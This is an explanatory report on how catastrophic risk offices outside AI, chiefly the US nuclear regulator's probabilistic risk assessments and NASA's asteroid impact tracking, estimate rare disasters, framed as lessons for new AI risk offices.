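# How technical agencies outside AI analyse rare catastrophes, and what carries over to AI risk offices

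## Why governments set up offices for disasters that have rarely happened

A catastrophic risk office is a standing public unit that analyses or prepares for rare disasters with very large consequences, such as a reactor meltdown, an asteroid impact or the deliberate release of a pathogen. Governments have run such offices since the 1970s, usually inside larger agencies, and many of the best documented are American. Several governments have recently added units for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the worst outcomes that specialists describe have never occurred. These new units have no track record of their own, and the closest substitute is the experience of the older offices.

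Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events large enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. Most catastrophic risk offices deal with events well below that threshold, such as a nuclear meltdown, which can empty a region without setting back civilisation. But analysts face much the same difficulty with these smaller events, because there are hardly any past cases to count.

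### Too few cases for statistics

An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by dividing last year's crashes by the number of cars, because crashes are common and next year will probably resemble last year. Counting is much less informative for a hazard that has not occurred in fifty years of records. A hazard with a 6% chance of occurring each year would still be absent from a fifty-year record about one time in twenty, so its absence rules out very little. Showing from experience alone, with the same confidence, that the yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an occurrence.

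The size of a catastrophe is as hard to estimate as its frequency. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, point out that catastrophes tend to be both rare and "fat-tailed", which means that the largest can be far larger than the others, so a historical average depends mostly on whether the record includes the one enormous case. For the very worst events, there may be no later record. Economists' work on recessions, floods and wars assumes that recovery will follow, which is impossible after extinction, according to a lecture the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May.

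When a disaster has rarely or never happened, analysts break the problem into smaller parts. In the early 1970s, American engineers tried to estimate the odds of a reactor meltdown, which *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short official history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls "an accident that had never happened before". There were too few meltdowns to calculate the odds directly, but pumps and valves do fail, and engineers can combine the odds of those smaller failures. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives similar advice. There is little direct evidence about the overall risk of nuclear war, but a narrower question, such as how reliably a border detector picks up a given level of radiation, may be easier to answer and more useful to the person deciding.

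### Costs now, benefits later or never

Preparation costs money now, but the official who funds it has no results to show if the disaster comes in forty years or never. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, an official who ignores it throughout a thirty-year career has a 99.7% chance of retiring before it happens. Political scientists have tried to measure how much voters reward preparedness.

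*The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to psychology and politics. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and for these dangers none do. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of possible deaths, and the threat of punishment or liability does too little to deter those who might cause the disaster. Wiener's case for acting early rests more on the inability to learn from experience than on uncertainty. Societies manage many uncertain risks by trial and error, but this fails if the first error is the catastrophe. He also observes that experts worry more than the public about these risks, the reverse of the usual pattern with familiar dangers. This is a reason for governments to employ some experts permanently.

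People can overreact to rare risks as well as neglect them. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, argue that the same mental shortcut can push people towards action or inaction. When a vivid recent disaster comes easily to mind, a rare risk can look larger than it is. The history of these offices fits this swing between inaction and action fairly well. For example, NASA created a new safety office within six months of losing the Space Shuttle Challenger. An office that keeps working between disasters may be as useful for moderating overreaction as for correcting neglect.

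In 2022, Congress considered how to prepare for rare catastrophes in general. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* cited the view of US intelligence analysts that unlikely, high-impact events may be difficult and expensive to prepare for, but that planning can still provide some resilience. The bill proposed an interagency committee. The provisions that became law that December instead required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment and report to Congress every ten years, a much smaller commitment than a permanent staff. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and gives likelihoods only "where feasible".

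### Four tasks, and who performs them

Catastrophic risk offices do some mix of analysis, warning, regulation and response. Analysis means estimating what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Warning means watching for a particular event and telling the people who must act. Regulation means setting and enforcing rules for whoever creates the hazard. Response means preparing to limit the harm, then limiting it when the event happens.

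The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is mainly a regulator, but it also does a lot of analysis. Its rules, oversight and enforcement make accidents less likely, and its staff and the nuclear industry use probabilistic methods as one way to evaluate the risk. The agency is in the middle of an overhaul. In a September 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) said the revisions under Executive Order 14300 involved 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated their combined effect on safety.

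NASA's safety organisation does analysis and a kind of internal regulation that applies only to NASA and its contractors. Its present form dates from the Challenger accident of January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard many hours of testimony in which nobody mentioned NASA's safety staff, and found that nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference with the booster manufacturer the day before the launch. According to NASA, the remedy was an office independent of the agency's programmes, whose head reports directly to the NASA Administrator. GAO, Congress's audit office, dates the new office to July 1986 and says its duties are to oversee, review, assess and approve all the agency's safety-related activities. Today the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance sets safety policy and oversees safety across NASA's centres and programmes,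 according to NASA's *Nathan Vassberg*, a profile of its acting chief. The office barely fits the definition, because the loss of a Shuttle kills its crew rather than a whole city. It belongs here because its engineers had to judge rare failures of a complicated machine from very little flight experience.

The Planetary Defense Coordination Office, also part of NASA, analyses and warns of threats from near-Earth objects (NEOs), which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within 30 million miles of Earth's orbit (NASA, *Planetary Defense Coordination Office*). NASA set up the office in 2016, and it pays for the telescope searches that find these objects. Johnson (2016), in *Planetary Defense Coordination Office Brief*, lists its aims as detecting possible impacts, assessing their effects and developing strategies to reduce the harm. The office also issues notices of close passes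 and warnings of possible impacts, as Space.com reported in *NASA Opens Planetary Defense Office to Protect Earth from Asteroids*. If nobody could deflect an object, FEMA would handle the emergency planning, and NASA would advise it on when and where the object would hit and with what effects.

Several US agencies share biosecurity work. The Department of Homeland Security has analysed the risk of biological attacks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention watches for outbreaks and issues warnings. The Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, in the Department of Health and Human Services, works on medical preparation and response.

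### Likelihood and consequence

NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* repeats the traditional definition of risk, which is likelihood multiplied by consequence. This product is useful because it lets an analyst combine many possible accidents into a single figure, but it can also be badly misleading.

One hypothetical hazard has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and another kills 100 people every year.

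| | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths per year | What fifty years would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hazard | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99.5% chance of no deaths, 0.5% chance of a million or more |
| Steady hazard | Certain | 100 | 100 | 5,000 deaths |

The steady hazard and the rare one have the same average toll but pose very different problems. Hospitals can plan for the steady hazard, and officials can check each year whether a safety measure has reduced the toll. Neither is possible with the rare hazard, which would overwhelm any hospital system on the day it happened.

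Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made this objection in a paper that still shapes the field. They preferred to say that risk is "probability *and* consequence", and defined it as a set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. These correspond to the questions of what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst can sort the scenarios by severity and add up their probabilities from the worst one downwards to get a risk curve, which gives the chance of at least a certain amount of damage. In the example, the yearly chance of at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 for the rare hazard and zero for the steady one, a difference that the average does not show. Modern NRC practice adds a fourth question, about how confident the analysts are in their answers to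 the other three. The 2022 law also requires separate estimates of likelihood and consequences.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, published in 2013, separates two sources of uncertainty. Chance variation ("aleatory" uncertainty) is randomness in the events themselves, and further study of the system does not reduce it. Lack of knowledge ("epistemic" uncertainty) shrinks as evidence comes in. For example, chance mostly determines whether a well-understood backup generator will start tonight. If astronomers are unsure whether a newly found asteroid will hit Earth in forty years, they mostly lack knowledge, since gravity has already almost entirely determined its path and more telescope time will narrow the answer. The distinction affects how an office should spend its money, because research can reduce a lack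 of knowledge, but protecting against chance usually requires backups, such as a spare generator.

For one-off events, Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a measure of what someone knows. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. The same scale can be used for an event that will happen once or never. They therefore think probabilities can be used even when data are scarce, and they describe the whole subject as "the science of handling the lack of data". The danger is that a hurried reader could mistake a number that expresses someone's confidence for a measured rate.

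A list of scenarios still leaves out the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability too, based partly on the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. They also noted that these omissions are no reason to prefer one course of action over another, because an analysis of any alternative would have omissions too. The NRC, by contrast, calls this problem completeness uncertainty in its glossary and classes it as something analysts cannot quantify. For a new technology the NRC's position seems safer, because a short record in which nothing has happened is weak evidence that unlisted scenarios are unlikely.

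### Other terms

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) | A method that lists the ways a system can fail, estimates how likely each is and how bad the result would be, and combines them |
| Fault tree | A diagram that works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it |
| Event tree | A diagram that works forwards from a triggering event through the success or failure of each safeguard |
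| Common-cause failure | One cause that disables several safeguards that designers meant to be independent, such as bad fuel in every backup generator |
| Core damage frequency | The estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that badly damage the fuel |
| Expert elicitation | A structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from specialists where data are scarce |
| Calibration | How closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur |
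| Statutory office | An office that a law requires to exist, as opposed to one that the executive created by its own decision |
| Full-time equivalent | A measure of staffing in which two half-time employees count as one |
| Frontier AI model | One of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time |
| Safety case | A written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use |

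### Kinds of evidence

The evidence about these offices and their methods varies widely in strength. A calculation such as a probabilistic risk assessment can show which combinations of failures matter most if its assumptions hold, but not that its list of scenarios is complete. Observation is better where it is possible, as with asteroids, which astronomers can count and track for decades, but few other hazards are visible so far ahead. Tests of expert judgement compare specialists' probabilities with checkable answers, but they don't show whether the same people do as well on unprecedented events. The accident record is the most direct check on an estimate, but it usually contains only a handful of cases.

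Other evidence concerns the institutions more than the numbers. Outside reviewers can find a flaw in a method but may not be able to supply the right figure. Auditors can establish whether an office did the work Congress gave it, but this doesn't show that the work made anyone safer. Case histories explain in detail how one office survived a change of government and another did not, though with so few cases it is hard to tell a cause from a coincidence. Statistical studies cover far more agencies and can identify general patterns, but many of those agencies do work unrelated to catastrophes.

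## Fault trees and event trees at the nuclear regulator

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the main way nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown. The NRC published the first full-scale PRA in 1975, withdrew support for part of it in 1979, and now uses the method in licensing and inspection.

### How analysts build a PRA

Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, a fire or the loss of power from the grid. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches at every safeguard. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) gives a simple tree for a burst cooling pipe. The safeguards are the system that shuts the reactor down, two emergency pumps that replace the lost water, and the equipment that keeps removing heat afterwards. Each route through the tree ends with a safe reactor or a damaged one, or continues in another tree.

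For a shorter example, suppose a plant loses grid power 0.1 times a year, or once a decade on average. It has two backup generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start with probability 0.02. If neither starts, the probability that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats is 0.1.

| Generators | Power back in time? | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
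| At least one starts | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.9996 | 0.09996 | Safe |
| Both fail | Yes | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 0.000036 | Safe |
| Both fail | No | 0.1 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 0.000004 | Core damage |

The bottom row is the answer: 4.0 in a million per year.

The 0.0004 comes from a fault tree for the loss of both generators, in which junctions called gates connect the failure to its causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. A generator might fail to start because of a flat battery (0.008), blocked fuel (0.007) or a valve that a mechanic left shut (0.005), which add up to 0.02. An AND gate means everything below it must go wrong, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities for the two generators and gets 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

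Analysts take the probabilities at the bottom of the tree from test and operating records where these exist. Twenty failures in 1,000 test starts, for instance, would give the 0.02. Human error is harder to estimate because operators may not behave in a real emergency as they do in a drill, so analysts have to rely more on judgement.

The analyst then adds up the frequencies of every route that ends in core damage, across the trees for all the triggering events, to get the core damage frequency. Lochbaum's example is 3.8 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or one accident every 26,316 years at a single reactor. Engineers call the analysis up to this point a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 adds the chance that the containment building fails and radioactive material escapes. Level 3 adds the harm to people and land, which depends on the weather and how many people live nearby.

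### Common-cause failure

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if the generators fail independently. In practice the same mechanic may service both, and both may run on the same bad fuel. Suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables the other one too:

- Both fail from a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001
- Both fail separately: (0.95 × 0.02)² = 0.019² = 0.000361
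- Both fail for either reason: 0.001 + 0.000361 = 0.001361
- Core damage: 0.1 × 0.001361 × 0.1 = 0.00001361, or about 13.6 in a million per year

This small overlap more than triples the risk, and shared causes account for almost three quarters of it. It also changes what the plant's owner should spend money on. A shared cause would probably disable a third generator too, in which case adding one would cut the risk only from 13.6 to 10.1 in a million. If all failures were independent, a third generator would cut the risk fiftyfold, from 4.0 to 0.08. Halving the proportion of shared failures, perhaps with separate fuel tanks and different mechanics, would cut the risk from 13.6 to 8.8 without a new generator.

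Shared failures are rare, so nobody knows the 5% precisely. If the true figure were anywhere from 1% to 10%, the answer would lie between 5.9 and 23.2 in a million. In a full PRA, analysts give each uncertain input a range, repeat the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and report the spread of results.

Disagreements over shared causes, which can disable all of a system's backups together, have produced far larger gaps between estimates than this. In the late 1960s, engineers argued about how often a reactor's automatic shutdown would fail when needed. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), an account by the NRC's historian, the reactor builder General Electric claimed the odds were less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee, estimated about one in a thousand because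 he had allowed for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 was another example. It burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400*). Operators could not monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to the systems they needed to shut it down.

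### Early attempts at a probability

Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Its regulators listed the accidents they considered credible, called "design-basis accidents", and required each plant to have safety features that could cope with them. Engineers call this approach deterministic. Regulators had to judge which accidents belonged on the list, but they did not have to calculate how likely each one was.

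In 1953 General Electric's director of statistics at Hanford, a government site that made plutonium, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and combining their probabilities. Within eight months the company found that it could not get realistic answers this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure. According to Bartel, the statisticians and reactor engineers also did not know each other's fields.

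WASH-740, the AEC's first major study of reactor accidents, estimated alarming consequences but had no reliable probability for them. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced it in 1957 to inform a law on accident liability. In its worst case, a reactor lost its cooling water, the emergency cooling and containment both failed, and the accident killed 3,400 people and caused $7 billion in property damage. A poll of experts put the chance at roughly one in a million per reactor-year. Some experts refused to give a number because they thought it would lend credence to the idea that the probability could be estimated.

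Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had become larger, so the new estimates were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths. According to Wellock, the AEC looked for probabilities to put this in context and got two answers. One, based on very limited operating data, put the likelihood of a major accident at no more than once in 500 years of operation. The other combined data with judgement and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The two answers differed by a factor of at least 200,000, and the AEC did not publish the update.

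### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC tried again largely for political reasons. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the unpublished update, the AEC refused but promised a new study. It was also under pressure from a new environmental law, a court defeat in 1971 and growing opposition to nuclear power. Its general manager hoped the study would bury WASH-740.

To give the work some independence, the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rasmussen worked part-time, and Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran the project day to day. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited Rasmussen, had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC first planned to assign a few staff members and spend about $200,000. The study eventually involved nearly 60 experts and, according to the NRC, cost $3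 million over three years.

The team's main advance was to combine two existing tools. It used fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for the US missile programme, to estimate how often a single system would fail. It then used event trees to show how failures in several systems could lead to an accident. The study, WASH-1400, applied both tools to two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom.

In May 1973 Rasmussen told the commissioners to expect a chance of about one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects, a figure that rested mostly on judgement. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. Meltdowns were far more likely than the AEC had assumed, though most did much less harm in the study than WASH-740 had suggested. Designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the largest contributors to the risk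 in the trees turned out to be small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. The study, which the AEC had commissioned partly as public relations, found weaknesses in the agency's own approach to safety.

The executive summary was much less careful than the analysis. It compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and natural disasters, whose frequencies are better known. AEC chair Dixy Lee Ray told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Congress had meanwhile decided to abolish the AEC because its duty to promote nuclear power conflicted with its duty to regulate it. The new NRC published the final report in October 1975.

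### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing the NRC, complained in 1977 that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. He asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven outside experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and they spent a year on a technical review.

The Lewis group endorsed the method and found fault trees useful. It credited WASH-1400 with making the study of reactor safety more rational, mapping the course many accidents would take, and setting out procedures for estimating risk where data exist. It also agreed that regulators had paid too little attention to small leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances to a plant's normal running).

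The group objected to the numbers and how the team had presented them. It thought the team had understated the uncertainty by a wide margin and had claimed too much in the executive summary for a study of two reactors. The team had used a doubtful model of how weather would spread radiation and had been unrealistically optimistic about how well people would evacuate. It had dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and had considered only reactors at full power. The group called some calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones".

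In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, called the earlier peer review inadequate, and warned against uncritical use of absolute risk figures. It still said the study offered important insights. But Tom Murley, who had worked on the project and later ran the NRC's reactor office, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while ambiguous instruments misled the operators. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, though it had not listed this exact sequence or studied this reactor design. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment. Levine, by then the NRC's head of research, was already trying to fill the gaps the Lewis group had found, and national laboratories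 began work on earthquakes, fires and human error. In 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, described PRA as important to licensing reviews, rules and research priorities.

A study can rank the causes of an accident well and still give an unreliable estimate of the total probability. WASH-1400's ranking was useful before anyone could check its overall probability, because that check requires decades of accident records. It also helped that the NRC had kept some of the people who knew how to do this kind of analysis.

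### Safety goals and the 1995 policy

To decide whether a plant is safe enough, a regulator needs a standard for acceptable risk as well as a core damage frequency. In August 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals based on the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. These goals correspond to 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death and 2 in a million per year for fatal cancer, which imply ordinary annual risks of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500.

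These goals limit the risk to each person, so they do not become stricter when a plant is near a large city. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, had proposed a different approach in 1967. He plotted the acceptable probability of a radioactive release against its size, and made the curve stricter for the largest releases because he believed people mind one large accident more than many small ones. Farmer's curve deals more directly with catastrophe, though the NRC's goals are easier to compare with everyday risks.

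Robert Bernero of the NRC argued in 1983 that the nuclear community had concentrated on overall safety goals at the expense of better uses of PRA, such as managing particular risks, including the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Progress on such risks could be slow. In 1975, WASH-1400 identified station blackout, the loss of both grid and backup power, as an important danger, but the NRC did not adopt a rule on it until 1988.

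The same year, the NRC asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to do a PRA. In December 1990, the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of five plants that drew on more than 15 years of new research and operating data, and on the judgement of expert panels where data were scarce. According to Bartel, its results were similar to those of WASH-1400, but it found the plants somewhat safer. NUREG-1150 also examined events such as earthquakes, which the earlier study had treated too lightly.

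In August 1995, the NRC issued a policy statement calling for more use of PRA in "all regulatory matters", as far as the methods and data could support it. The NRC intended PRA to complement the deterministic approach and "defence in depth", the practice of having several layers of protection in case one fails. Two guides put this policy into practice. Regulatory Guide 1.174 (1998) covers the use of PRA to justify changes at a particular plant, and Regulatory Guide 1.200 (2004) covers how to judge whether a PRA is good enough for such decisions.

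### The Union of Concerned Scientists' objections

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, published the most detailed attack on these plant studies. Lochbaum (2000), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, listed six unrealistic assumptions. Analysts assumed that plants obeyed all safety requirements, had no design errors and did not age, that reactor vessels could not burst, and that workers seldom made serious mistakes. They also counted only damage to the reactor core, ignoring the spent fuel in storage pools.

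Lochbaum had strong evidence on design errors, and the NRC largely conceded the point. Plants reported 3,540 such errors between 1985 and 1994, or nearly one a day. At a public meeting in January 1999, Ashok Thadani, the NRC's director of research, called their absence from risk assessments a recognised weakness. Thadani said that a design error is a blunder that a plant either has or does not have, so analysts cannot treat it as a random failure. This is a poor reason to leave design errors out, since a probability can also express an analyst's uncertainty about whether a plant already has a flaw.

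The plant studies attributed 5–8% of the risk to human performance. A government laboratory examined 20 real incidents and attributed more than 90% of their importance, on average, to people's actions. The figures are not directly comparable, because something had already gone wrong in the incidents the laboratory examined. But the laboratory found that the plant studies mostly left out the kinds of error that had mattered in those incidents, including hidden mistakes and several failures at once.

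Lochbaum also showed how much the calculated risk depended on who did the calculation. The Callaway plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas have the same design, but a flood in the same electrical room was calculated to be ten times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the owner first calculated one core damage accident in 3,030 years and later revised this to one in 12,500. The NRC had no formal standard for a PRA at the time. Regulatory Guide 1.200 partly filled this gap four years later by giving the NRC a way to judge the technical quality of a study.

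Another check is to compare a PRA's inputs with experience. One owner calculated that a backup shutdown system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. At that rate, all the American reactors with such a system would together report one failure every 40 to 119 years. Lochbaum quickly found three failure reports from 1996 to 1998 alone, including one of a system that had been out of action for at least 13 years. These reports are very hard to reconcile with the owner's figure, though three cases are too few to give a precise failure rate.

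In a later article, Lochbaum claimed that owners and the NRC still disagreed as much as ever. For the ten most significant events of 1969–1979, the industry's risk estimates averaged 11.8% of the NRC's. For ten serious violations after 2000, they averaged 12.7%. The first average is misleading because it includes the Three Mile Island meltdown, which both sides scored at 100%. The other nine average about 2%, so the gap had narrowed considerably. Selecting the events the NRC rated most serious also tends to exaggerate the difference. Even so, an eightfold gap is large, and the owners' estimates were lower in both samples.

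These disagreements matter in practice because owners can use a PRA to justify fewer tests. The NRC allowed one Iowa plant to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. Lochbaum wanted the agency to stop such reductions until it had fixed the studies. But PRA can also show that rules are too weak. Levine compared the regulations of 1975 with WASH-1400 and found some too strict and others inadequate. The method is not biased towards stricter or looser rules, but an owner who pays for the study has more reason to look for savings than for new costs.

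### PRA in NRC rules in 2026

At existing reactors, the NRC uses PRA to decide which equipment deserves the most attention and how serious a violation is. If inspectors discover that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts set its chance of working to zero for that period and recalculate the risk of core damage. The NRC uses the increase to help decide whether to rate the violation green, white, yellow or red, and whether to send a special inspection team.

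PRA now has a larger role for new reactors. The NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect on April 29, more than a year before the deadline Congress had set. Companies can seek a licence under Part 53 or under the older rules. The older rules were developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water, but many new designs use other coolants. These designs have no long list of familiar accidents, so applicants have to work out how the designs could fail.

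*§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, in the official online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires an applicant to carry out a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination of them. The applicant must use the results to help choose which accidents the design has to handle, to decide which equipment matters most for safety, and to check that there are enough layers of protection. The plant's owner must update the analysis at least every five years. The rule still requires a conservative, deterministic analysis of design-basis accidents, in which only equipment formally classed as safety-related is available. This second analysis may reveal something the PRA missed.

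The draft rule would have required every applicant to do a PRA. Many companies and industry groups objected that this was excessive for simple designs, and some argued that a 2024 law obliged the NRC to allow alternatives. The NRC (2026) accepted part of this argument in its response to public comments, but acknowledged that the alternatives were still being developed. It refused to let applicants rely entirely on analysing one worst-case accident, because a single event could not show which equipment, staff and procedures a plant needs.

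Other comments repeated the old doubts that no PRA can include every scenario and that nobody can check its total against data. The NRC replied that Part 53 also uses deterministic analysis and engineering judgement. Another commenter said that new reactors lack the operating experience to make a PRA worthwhile. The NRC answered that this lack of experience would be a problem under any licensing system. That is true, but it is a stronger argument for building in wide safety margins than for trusting the calculated figure.

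Part 53 requires applicants to propose their own measures and targets for overall risk, subject to the NRC's acceptance, but sets no numerical limit itself (eCFR, *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents*). The 1986 goals are one acceptable choice, but the NRC declined a request to make them compulsory. The requirement is still stronger than before. For decades, the NRC could consider overall risk figures in its decisions but did not formally require them, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). The new requirement's strictness will depend on which targets the NRC accepts.

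Since 2009 the NRC had required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit the plant. It removed this requirement from Part 53, partly because airport and cockpit security had improved and partly because applicants' risk analyses would already cover a wide range of hazards. Yet Part 53 does not specifically require applicants to analyse a deliberate act that causes a large fire or explosion. Equipment failure rates are of little use in analysing such an attack, because an attacker can choose the plant's weakest point.

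Outsiders may find it difficult to check the new analyses. New York State objected to letting applicants submit only a summary of their PRA. The NRC replied that an earlier requirement to submit everything had proved impractical, and that it would put on record whatever it needed to justify its decision.

Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported a 553-page proposal in July to rewrite the licensing rules. It would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants and make more use of risk-informed methods, according to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The proposal is part of the overhaul under Executive Order 14300, and the agency is now less independent of the White House than it was before 2025.

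## Counting and tracking asteroids

Any asteroid that will hit Earth in 2060 is already orbiting the Sun, so astronomers can look for the hazard itself, whereas nuclear engineers have to infer the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Planetary defence is therefore mostly finding asteroids and measuring their paths, although someone still has to decide when a possible impact is worth a warning.

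The asteroid 2024 YR4 is the best-documented recent case. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to severely damage a city. For a few weeks in early 2025, astronomers could not rule out that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

### From a telescope to an impact probability

ATLAS, a NASA-funded network of survey telescopes, spotted asteroid 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach. About three hours later, ATLAS reported four positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects these measurements from observatories worldwide. The centre posts unconfirmed objects on a public web page, and observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia soon found the asteroid again. According to Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, the centre had enough data to announce the discovery twelve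 hours after the first image. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA's planetary defence office, adds that the Japanese observer was an independent astronomer with a 26-centimetre telescope, and that software handled the announcement automatically.

The next step is to work out the orbit. NASA's Center for Near Earth Object Studies, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, runs a program called Sentry. It finds the orbit that best fits the measurements, along with the range of other orbits they allow, and checks whether the asteroid could hit Earth on any of them in the next 100 years. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs a second system, Aegis, and an Italian company runs a third, NEODyS. All three found that asteroid 2024 YR4 could hit Earth in 2032. Their first probabilities ranged from 0.044% to 0.054% (Farnocchia, Fenucci and colleagues, 2026,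 *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*).

### Why the probability rises before it falls

A small error in an asteroid's measured speed becomes a large error in its position years later. The possible positions of 2024 YR4 on the day in 2032 therefore formed a long, thin line. The impact probability was the share of that line that crossed Earth, with likelier positions counting for more. Farnocchia and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve:

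impact probability ≈ c / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−μ² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the best estimate of the asteroid's miss distance, σ is the uncertainty in that estimate (one standard deviation), and c is the width of the target. The figures imply a target about 16,000 km wide, somewhat wider than Earth because Earth's gravity pulls passing objects in.

Suppose an asteroid is going to miss by 200,000 km, and the best estimate is right from the start. New observations then only reduce the uncertainty:

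| Uncertainty (km) | Impact probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% |
| 500,000 | 1.2% |
| 200,000 | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.004% |

At first, the line of the asteroid's possible positions is so long that Earth covers very little of it. As the line shortens, Earth covers more of it and the probability of impact rises. If the asteroid is going to miss, the probability peaks when the uncertainty equals the miss distance, then collapses as the line shrinks away from Earth. The probability eventually climbs to 100% if the asteroid is on a collision course. Astronomers therefore expect an early rise from many near misses as well as from a hit, and cannot know beforehand how high the peak will be.

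The real numbers followed this pattern. On 18 February 2025 the best estimate was a miss of 120,000 km, with an uncertainty of 153,000 km, and Sentry calculated an impact probability of 3.1%. Measurements reported the next day changed the estimated miss to 200,000 km and the uncertainty to 126,000 km, and the probability fell to 1.5%. The formula gives 3.1% and 1.4% for the two days. By 24 February the probability was 0.004%. Farnocchia and colleagues simulated the following months for ten orbits chosen at random from those still possible on 18 February. The probability fell well below 1% by early April in seven cases and in May in another, and rose above 10% in the other two.

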